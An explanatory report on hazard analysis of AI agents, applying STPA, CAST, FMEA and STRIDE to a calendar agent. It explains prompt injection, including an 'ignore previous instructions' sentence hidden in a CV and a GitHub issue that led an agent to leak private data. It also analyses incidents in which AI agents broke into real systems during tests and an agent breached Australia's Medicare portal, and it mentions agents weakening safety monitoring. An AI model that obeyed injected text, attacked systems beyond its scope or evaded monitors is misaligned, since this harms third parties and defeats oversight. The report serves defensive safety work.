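# Hazard analysis of AI systems whose components interact and whose trust boundaries change during operation

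## What hazard analysis is and what a trust boundary is

Hazard analysis is the work of finding out how a system could cause a loss, early enough to change the system. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, published in April 2026, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes that most hazard analysis tools are 50 to 70 years old. Engineers made them for electromechanical systems, where the usual cause of a loss was a broken part. An application built around a language model can cause harm even when every part works as designed, because the harm comes from the combination of parts. Security engineers call the line between what a system may trust and what it may not a trust boundary. In many applications built around language models, this boundary shifts while the system runs. Anyone who analyses an AI application therefore needs some vocabulary from both safety engineering and security,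 which developed separately.

### The parts of an AI application

The system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program, often called the harness, assembles the text that the model reads and acts on the text that it writes. The model's *context* is all the text, from any source, that it reads before its next output. *Tools* are functions that the harness runs at the model's request, for example to look something up, edit a file or send mail. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools and reading their results. Some tools come with the application. Others come from a *tool server*, a program that offers tools to agents, often through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many agents have a memory, which carries text from one session to the next, and some hand parts of a job to other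 agents.

A hazard analysis also covers people. A developer writes the standing instructions, a user makes requests, and an administrator may decide which tools can run without approval. The analysis includes outsiders with no account on the system too, because their emails and web pages end up in the context.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent of this kind, which is the running example here. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a user's calendar. The published version has only three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` modifies an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. For illustration, this report adds an outside tool server for booking meeting rooms, which the user connects when the agent is already in use.

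### Once round the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a calendar agent can work the same way. The harness combines the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

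Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes Claude Code in much the same way and notes that people can intervene before a requested tool runs, when the harness can block the call or hold it for approval. If the call is refused, the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Doshi et al. give an example of what can happen in one pass through this loop. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and proposes moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment, even though no attacker is involved.

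The appending step needs attention because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the title a stranger gave to an event all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts. Bolin explains that in the interface Codex uses, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how strongly such labels affect which role a model assigns to text. It used classifiers trained on models' internal states to detect the assigned role, and found that style outweighed the label. Text that sounds like a user registers as the user's even when it is labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured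 the most.

*Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C's definition focuses on the developer, who combines trusted instructions with untrusted content and then treats the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated them. This definition is useful for hazard analysis because it locates the flaw in the application's design, where someone can address it.

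Older technologies had the same problem and largely solved it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection with the old telephone network, in which a caller could whistle commands to the switch until engineers moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Databases have a similar fix, the parameterised query, which prevents the database engine from treating a user's input as a command. David C doubts that language models will get one, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) and has no separate category for instructions. In the calendar agent, an attacker can inject instructions through an event description, because anyone who can send the user an invitation can write its description, and `list_events` returns descriptions with the other event details.

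### Loss, hazard, failure, threat and risk

The safety terms below follow the handbook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that Leveson developed (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or the disclosure of private information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings.

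Distinguishing hazards from losses separates what designers can control from what they cannot. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but they can't control the wind or do much about how near the next town is, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard, because an aircraft that never flies is useless. For the calendar agent, disclosure of private information is a loss, and one hazard is that the agent sends details of an event to somebody with no right to them. Disclosure then depends on whether that person reads the email.

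A *failure* occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts with experience of older methods tend to write failures down as hazards. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from a list of such causes will miss the hazards that arise when nothing fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. The devices worked perfectly, but tow trucks had to clear the decks. In the case of the medical appointment, `send_email` likewise sent what it received. One can blame the model, but it has no requirement to violate until somebody writes down what a notification may contain.

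Security engineers usually begin from a *threat*. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a well-written threat describes the actor who exploits a weakness, the preconditions, what the actor does and the consequences. The definition of a hazard includes no actor. A planted instruction or a mistake by the model can expose the same private details to the same wrong person, and an analysis that covers only attackers finds the first cause but misses the second.

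In engineering, *risk* usually combines the severity of a loss with its likelihood. Estimating that likelihood means treating failures as random events with a measurable frequency, and Leveson and Thomas object that neither software nor people behave that way. Leveson's 2026 article instead defines risk by how well the controls can keep the system within its safety constraints. This definition is more useful for an agent because nobody has a reliable figure for how often a given model will write the wrong sentence in an email, but an analyst can establish whether anything would stop that email from being sent.

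### The control loop and how it goes wrong

Leveson's approach is based on the feedback control loop, which is how a thermostat keeps a room warm. The calendar agent also fits this model.

| Part | What it is | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A person, program, model or organisation that issues control actions to something else | The model with its harness |
| Control action | A command or constraint that a controller applies to the process it controls | A call to `update_event` or `send_email` |
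| Controlled process | Whatever the control actions act on | The calendar and the outgoing mail |
| Feedback | Information about the controlled process that returns to its controller | The output of `list_events`; a report that a call succeeded |
| Process model | What a controller believes about the present state of what it controls | What the context implies about who attends, what is private and what has already changed |
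| Decision rule | The way a controller chooses an action, given those beliefs | The developer's instructions and the model's trained behaviour |

When the controller is software, "believes" is figurative. In a conventional program, the process model is a set of variables that an engineer can read. A language model has no such set, and the closest thing an analyst can inspect is the context. Control loops are also layered, since the user controls the agent, and the developer and the administrator constrain what both can do. A diagram of all the controllers with their control actions and feedback is called the system's *control structure*.

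A loop can go wrong at any of its parts, and Leveson and Thomas illustrate several of these problems with an airliner's automatic braking unit. The decision rule may be faulty. For example, the crew may see a warning that the unit has a fault but leave it switched on because their procedures never told them to switch it off. The process model may also be wrong even though the feedback was right. During anti-skid braking, the wheel speed can briefly reach zero, and the unit will not brake if its process model registers this as the aircraft having stopped.

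Feedback may also be missing, late or false. If the signal for touchdown never arrives, the unit keeps treating the aircraft as airborne. On the Mars Polar Lander, the feedback was false. The landing legs produced spurious sensor signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as contact with the ground and shut down the descent engines 40 metres up. The calendar agent's feedback would be late if Bob had moved the meeting himself since the agent last called `list_events`.

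Finally, a controller can choose the right action, but the action may not be carried out. Suppose `update_event` times out and the agent, receiving no report of the failure, emails everyone the new time. The calendar still shows the old time, but the attendees expect the new one. Leveson and Thomas describe assuming that earlier commands took effect as a common flaw. This assumption does the most damage where no feedback would reveal the mistake.

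### STAMP and the Moerdijk explosion

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is Leveson's theory of accidents, built on this loop. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, distinguished accidents caused by failed components from those that arise in the interactions among components, which she called "system accidents", a term from Charles Perrow. She counted the Mars lander among the latter because its components had met their specified requirements. The 2026 statement of the model keeps component failure as one cause among several. In STAMP, safety means enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves, and a loss occurs when interactions among people, machines and surroundings violate those constraints. STAMP is a model of causes, which STPA applies before a loss by working from losses to the scenarios that could produce them. A companion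 method, CAST, applies the model after a loss.

Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels. The first is *what* happened, the events that led directly to the loss. The second is *who and how*, the conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who did not notice an alarm. The third is *why*, the missing controls that let those conditions exist, such as poor handling of change, complacency, or production pressure. Removing a third-level cause prevents the most accidents because these causes recur across an organisation or an industry, whereas first-level causes tend to be specific to one accident.

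Her main illustration is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor during a short maintenance stop and were restarting the plant. The procedure included warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the new pellets and gave off gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose past its maximum level. An automatic protection system, working as designed, closed the outlet to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also stopped the gas from escaping. The operators kept heating, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

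Leveson notes that no physical control had failed until the reactor itself gave way, yet every fault in the loop was present. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was climbing. They thought the start-up was going too slowly, so they added heat. Their work instructions left out the nitrogen flow, which everybody wrongly considered unimportant. The automatic process control was configured for normal running and gave them little or no help during a start-up. Afterwards, three containment valves that were supposed to work by remote control had to be turned by hand, but nobody could get to them because of the fire.

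The third-level causes are further removed from the explosion. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test, even though the change had already led to similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell sites. Dutch inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Leveson is applying her own theory to an accident that the Dutch Safety Board had investigated in terms of failures, and she concedes that the Board's report doesn't explain some decisions, such as why the control system had no emergency stop. But the sequence of events does not depend on her theory, and a list of broken parts would not have explained it.

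### Trust boundaries

Trust in software can expire, just as the catalyst was safe when tested but unsafe later. Security engineers usually record trust in a data-flow diagram, with shapes for programs, data stores and outside parties and arrows for the data that passes between them. Where an arrow joins areas with different levels of trust, they mark the trust boundary by drawing a dashed line across it, often in red. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling gives the edge between the public internet and a private network as one example, and Microsoft's *Trust boundary* adds connections to third-party services. A call that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to validate the data or block it.

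The term "trust boundary" appears in the second edition of the manual *Writing Secure Code*, from 2003, but not in the first, from 2002, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* The same blog's *Threat Model Thursday* lists three meanings from a 2020 paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues (levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, and facts about deployment) and adds a fourth, in which a control separates two parties and thereby creates the boundary. A broader definition works better for hazard analysis, in which a trust boundary is a place where data, authority or commands pass between parties that are trusted differently. This definition includes crossings that have no control, which the fourth meaning would exclude, so they still appear on the diagram and a reviewer can see that they are unguarded.

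*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven trust boundaries in an agent system. They lie between user and agent, outside content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, the running program and its host computer, memory and future sessions, and the supply chain and the organisation that uses it. Some of these have no counterpart in a diagram of an ordinary web application. The memory boundary separates one session from later ones, because text that an agent stores in one session can influence its behaviour in another.

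A trust boundary drawn at design time is accurate only if everything stays on its own side, which may not happen once the agent is running. On the designer's diagram, the calendar agent is trusted and a stranger's invitation is not. The first call to `list_events` puts the stranger's words into the same context as the developer's instructions, and from then on either the words or the instructions may have shaped the next tool call. When the user connects the room-booking server, the agent gains tools that were not on the diagram. Bolin points out that an MCP server can even change its list of tools during a conversation. Codex does not extend its sandbox, the restricted environment in which its own shell commands run, to tools from MCP servers. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a class of agents that alter themselves more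 deeply. These agents, of which OpenClaw is the best known, install software packages and keep long-lived state on the user's own computer while they run.

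## How AI systems cause losses when no component has failed

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the STAMP method for analyzing past accidents, is worth learning before STPA, which is used to predict hazards. Both methods look for the same flaws in a control loop, but an accident investigator can check an explanation against what happened. Three recent cases can be used for practice: an agent published the contents of a private code repository, several models attacked real companies during security tests, and an agent broke into a government health portal nearly three months before anyone told the government. Two of the cases involved a defect that somebody had to fix, but a defect doesn't explain the whole loss in any of the three.

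### The steps of CAST

Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, set out the method for a European benchmarking exercise in 2016 and 2017. The investigator first draws the control structure as it stood at the time of the loss and then takes four steps:

1. Start at the bottom, with the process in which the loss occurred. Identify the failures and unsafe interactions there, and ask why the controls against this kind of loss did not work.
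2. Move up the structure one controller at a time. For each, record its responsibilities for preventing the loss, what it did or omitted that was unsafe, and why. The reasons include flaws in its process model and the circumstances in which it acted.
3. Look for factors that affected several controllers at once, such as the safety culture, the way the organisation keeps and shares safety information, poor coordination, and changes over time.
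4. Recommend changes that remove or reduce the unsafe behaviour. Leveson notes that these often involve missing feedback.

CAST has no separate entry for trust boundaries, but they fit into the second step. A controller's process model includes what it treats as inside or outside a boundary, and this can be wrong, just as an operator's estimate of the pressure in a reactor can be.

The method does not look for a root cause. People often define a root cause as an event whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and most accidents contain many such events. According to Leveson, investigators usually pick one by working backwards until they reach something they can call the root cause. They often stop at the operator, which the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen attributed to the difficulty of continuing backwards "through" a human. A language model is an equally convenient place to stop.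 Leveson argues instead that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate control structure. That is too general to count as a finding about any one accident, but it keeps the investigator asking questions after finding the first plausible cause.

Outsiders often lack the information they need to analyze the upper levels of the control structure. Leveson wrote down the questions that CAST would have prompted where the official report on the Moerdijk accident gave no answer. Someone reading an AI company's account of its own accident can also write down the questions it leaves unanswered.

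### An agent that published private data

In May 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs staged an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share project files in repositories. The agent used GitHub's own tool server and had the access rights of a user with both public and private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing injected instructions. When the user asked the agent to deal with the open issues, it read this one, fetched material from a private repository and put it in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could see it.

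The loss is the disclosure of private information, yet no component at the bottom of the control structure failed. GitHub's server allowed each call because the user had permission to read the private repository and write to the public one. The two calls caused harm only in combination, and the server had no rule about combining calls.

The user believed the request concerned only the public repository, but the model treated the text of the issue as part of the task. GitHub's permission system attributed every call to the user because it arrived with the user's credentials. The user got no warning that the proposed change contained private material, and the material was not labelled with its source. Everyone had assumed a trust boundary around the account, with the agent inside and strangers outside. Once the agent had read the issue, a stranger's text was also inside that boundary and could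 direct the agent to use any of the account's permissions.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and sorted 284 distinct attacks by mechanism. Their classification separates prompt injection from attacks that manipulate a tool's interface. The GitHub case is prompt injection, so an investigator would not find the cause by searching the tool server for a bug. They also stress that an attacker may insert malicious text long before it takes effect. A planted issue can sit in a repository for weeks until the user makes a routine request. If the investigator's timeline begins with that request, the user will appear to have caused the loss.

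### Security tests that reached the real internet

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the exercise environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was misconfigured and left the models connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

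In the incident that Anthropic considered the most serious in July, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before the registry removed it about an hour later, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it could not abort its task.

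| Controller | What it assumed | What was true | Feedback or information it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | The environment was sealed, so models could run without the safeguards of released versions | The internet was reachable | A check of every route to the internet before the run; live monitoring of the logs |
| Irregular | Its machines had no live internet access | They had it | The same checks |
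| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared the fictional target's name belonged to the exercise | The company had nothing to do with it | A list of the systems in scope |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | It was real | An unambiguous statement; it had many weaker signs and discounted them |
| The research model | It was in a replica of the internet, and neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors | The machines belonged to real organisations | Notice that its target had shut down; a way to end the task |

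The trust boundary assumed to surround the test environment did not exist. Anthropic ran the models without the usual safeguards to measure what they could do, which it considered safe only if the environment contained them. The decision to remove the safeguards therefore depended on containment that nobody had verified. Whether any component failed depends on what was specified. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. An analyst using CAST would ask whether their agreement required isolation and who was responsible for testing it.

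Feedback to the company was also slow. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. By then, the earliest of the four Claude incidents was about six months old. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator that is to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

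### What the models made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On that reading, the models had received false information and acted reasonably on it. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in its September assessment, concluding that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs and that two flaws in the models had contributed to the incidents. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

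Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the recorded runs. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real in its written reasoning. Part of this gap may arise because the copies were asked directly and had nothing else to do, while the original model was busy with a task. But inattention can't explain most of the gap, because in its reasoning the original model described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation.

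Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a wrong process model had been the only fault, correcting it should have changed the action, so the AI model's decision rule was also at fault. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

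The other two models that Anthropic examined in depth went wrong at different points of the loop. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed, almost without question, that it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model proceeded much less often. The research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong answer. Later it recognised a real company and stopped. The July report treated this as an encouraging sign, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

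### A breach that took months to report

On 19 June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct implications as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

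The portal had a vulnerability, so this case includes a defective component. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had relied on a boundary between the public reporting page and the files behind it, but the agent crossed that boundary. OpenAI's boundary was also wrong, in a different way. The agent was internal to the company and ran without the usual safeguards of its public models, but it could act on other people's computers. An investigator would want to know what instructions the agent had about non-public data, to determine whether it broke a rule or nobody had written one.

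Higher up the control structure, feedback was missing. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia at least 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours after it was sent and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The inbox and the sweep both worked as they had been set up to, but the Prime Minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Until then, the people responsible for overseeing national cybersecurity had no reason to think that anything had happened.

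The Australian government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Such a duty would address the delay after OpenAI knew of the incident, but would do little about the weeks before, when the company had not yet found anything to report. Finding problems in that earlier period requires monitoring agents while they run. The monitoring also needs protection, since OpenAI reported cases in October 2026 in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

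### Blaming the model or the system

The misconfiguration explains how the models in Anthropic's tests could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them after seeing signs that the companies were real. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four Anthropic incidents to the misconfiguration as the one root cause. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute counts against this, because Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet when the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

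The rival explanation, that the model misbehaved, is not sufficient in the case of Mythos 5. It would be sufficient only if the model had a clear requirement and the information it needed to comply, and if a better model in the same position could have prevented the loss so reliably that nobody would want another control. Neither condition holds. Its prompt contained a false statement about the network and no limits on where to search. In a simulated reconstruction of the exercise, newer models behaved better but still took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs.

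There is some evidence about what each candidate repair would achieve for the Anthropic incidents. Most of it comes from Anthropic's replays and simulations, in which earlier misbehaviour in the transcript or an artificial setting may have influenced the model.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in favour of continuing | Change the training, and test for this before release | Severely harmful action in roughly 80% of simulated runs for Mythos 5 and roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
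| The model loses sight of the limits of its task | Restate the scope during the run | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% when it came three turns earlier, and none without a reminder |
| The model has no acceptable way to give up | Provide a command that ends the task without penalty | The research model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down, but in only 40% within ten turns of a later point |
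| The environment is open | Isolate it and check every route out | Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents |

The repairs to the system are mostly quicker to make and, in these figures, often more effective. They are also available to developers who build on another company's model and cannot retrain it. In the GitHub case, a model that never mistook an issue for an instruction would have prevented the disclosure, but no developer can count on having one. The agent's designer can, however, restrict what the agent may publish after it reads a stranger's text. Repairing the Medicare portal's vulnerability protects only that portal. The next agent may find a vulnerability elsewhere, and a faster route for reports would help in both cases.

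Explaining a loss by interactions can also understate the part a bad component played. Investigators using CAST ask why an action made sense to the person who took it, because they assume that hardly anyone knowingly causes an accident. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for language models, and a model's own explanation of its action is weak evidence. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question described the answer as private. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of its monitors, one that examined the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's account of its surroundings as true. Feedback about a controller has to come from a source other than the controller. However, investigators can replay a model from the moment before a decision and change one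 piece of evidence at a time, which they cannot do with the operators at Moerdijk.

### Hindsight bias

The inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash in Britain concluded that hindsight can make almost any human action or decision look flawed. Leveson quotes it in her account of CAST and identifies phrases that signal this bias, such as "he could have" and "she should have". A sentence like that may be true without explaining why the person acted that way. Anthropic's July report lists measures that "could have prevented these incidents", including closer checks of internet access and of the logs. More usefully, it also explains that the danger was easy to overlook because an exercise with only fictional companies can seem low-risk when nothing inside it is real. Staff at other laboratories may believe the same today, so the belief belongs in the analysis as a flaw in the staff's process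 model.

Readers who know that the internet was real will find the models' reasoning more absurd than the evidence alone warrants. Designers of security exercises deliberately include realistic details. The research model found a genuine security certificate, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. Showing each output to a fresh copy of the model reduces this bias, because the copy does not know how the run ended. The copies judged that only 66% of the research model's evidence pointed to a real internet.

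An investigator can turn each "should have" into a question about what the controller knew at the time. If the complaint is that Services Australia should have read OpenAI's email sooner, the investigator can ask how its staff were supposed to distinguish that email from the other tips in a public inbox. If they couldn't, a separate channel for urgent notices from AI companies is a better fix than checking the inbox more diligently.

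## Choosing a method of analysis

Hazard analysis is done before any loss has happened, so the analyst has no actual accident to work back from. The standard methods differ mainly in their starting point, which can be a part that might break, an accident to prevent, a flow that might deviate, a command that might be unsafe, or an attacker. The choice has a large effect on what the analysis finds.

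### Methods built around failures and deviations

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts or the steps in a process. For each one, the analysts ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how anyone would notice. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. An FMEA of the calendar agent's `send_email` tool would list failures such as not sending a message, sending it twice or sending it to the wrong address. The method covers each part thoroughly but tends to miss losses caused by interactions between parts that are each working correctly.

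A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and asks which events could combine to cause it, joining them with AND and OR until they need no further explanation. The tree yields *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Suppose that a private detail reaches a colleague only if the model writes it into an email and a filter then misses it. This tree has one cut set with two members, and its probability is:

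P(written and missed) = P(written) × P(missed, given that it was written)

If each probability is 1% and the two events are independent, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000. But if the filter is a second language model that misreads the same ambiguous event title, it would miss most of what the first model lets through, and the combined probability would approach 1 in 100. An analyst who doesn't suspect this dependence won't find it in the fault tree, and the tree covers only accidents that someone thought to put at the top.

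A *bow-tie diagram* shows the path a hazard may take to a severe consequence, as OECD's *Bow tie barrier analysis* explains. A critical event is in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree on the right that branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. The barriers appear along the paths, so managers can quickly see what stands between a cause and a loss. However, the diagram can make barriers look more independent than they are. A user's approval and a content filter count as two barriers, but if both rely on the agent's own summary of an email, one misleading summary gets past both.

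*HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through the drawings of a plant section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure. For each deviation, such as "no flow", the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. HAZOP therefore covers more than broken parts, and an analyst could also apply it to text. For example, an analyst who applies "as well as" to the calendar agent's notification would consider that the email might contain something private as well as the new time.

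A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for deviations from intended behaviour in each section of a system. If an agent chooses its own next step, the team has few fixed sections to examine. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered HAZOP for analysing AI agents inside an AI developer, but set it aside because it assumes well-defined process steps with a clear design intent and does not allow for an adversary.

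### STPA, STECA and FRAM

STPA starts from losses and then examines the commands that could lead to them. It has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts identify the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
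3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe action would not take effect.

Analysts often go through STPA more than once. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains that the fourth step may lead them to add a controller, and that they then repeat the process on the new structure because the addition may cause problems of its own. STPA needs only a rough idea of who controls what, so it can begin before a detailed design exists. But it depends heavily on the diagram, so analysts will overlook any controller left out of it.

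The same four steps also work for security, since Leveson treats deliberate and accidental causes alike. A planted invitation and an out-of-date calendar can both give the agent a false process model, so both belong in the fourth step. However, STPA doesn't include a catalogue of attack techniques, so an analyst with no security experience may write "the feedback is false" without realising how easily an outsider can falsify it.

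*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) applies similar ideas to an early document describing how a system should operate. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the safety responsibilities are adequate and whether the controllers coordinate. If a plan for the calendar agent lets users connect tool servers, the analyst would ask who may disconnect one and how that person would know to do so. The document may omit a control that exists, so the designers have to say whether each gap is real.

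Erik Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) starts from a description of how people actually work. The analyst describes each activity by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then asks how ordinary variation in several activities could combine into a hazard. For example, a user may read every draft email in the first week but approve them at a glance by the tenth, just as a new room-booking server makes the drafts longer. Private details are then more likely to get through, even though nothing has failed. FRAM depends on knowing how people work, which is hard to establish before anyone has used the product. It also gives less direct guidance than STPA on which commands to constrain. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to the same scenario and got complementary findings.

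### Threat modelling with STRIDE

Security engineers often work through a data-flow diagram with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that originated at Microsoft:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone or something else.
- **Tampering** is changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise.
- **Information disclosure** is exposing data to someone with no right to it.
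- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights that one should not have.

In a common version of STRIDE, the analyst checks each element of a data flow diagram against six types of threat. All six can apply to a program. The analyst usually considers tampering, disclosure and denial of service for a data flow, and spoofing and repudiation for an outside party. Data flows that cross a trust boundary get the closest attention.

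STRIDE is quick to learn and helps find attacks that a safety engineer might never consider. It is weaker at finding losses that involve no attacker or that depend on several permitted steps in sequence. STPA's control structure goes out of date just as STRIDE's data-flow diagram does, so neither method accounts for changes in trust boundaries unless someone updates the diagram.

### One question about the calendar agent

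Doshi and colleagues chose STPA for the calendar agent because it focuses on interactions. An analyst can see how it differs from FMEA and STRIDE by asking how moving the meeting with Bob could reveal why the user is busy.

| Method | Starting point | What the analyst would probably write down | What the analyst could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The `send_email` tool | The message does not go out, goes out twice or goes to the wrong address | A message that reaches the right colleague but contains private details |
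| STRIDE | The arrow from the agent to the colleagues, which crosses a trust boundary | Someone intercepts the email; a planted invitation makes the agent send private details | The same disclosure with no attacker |
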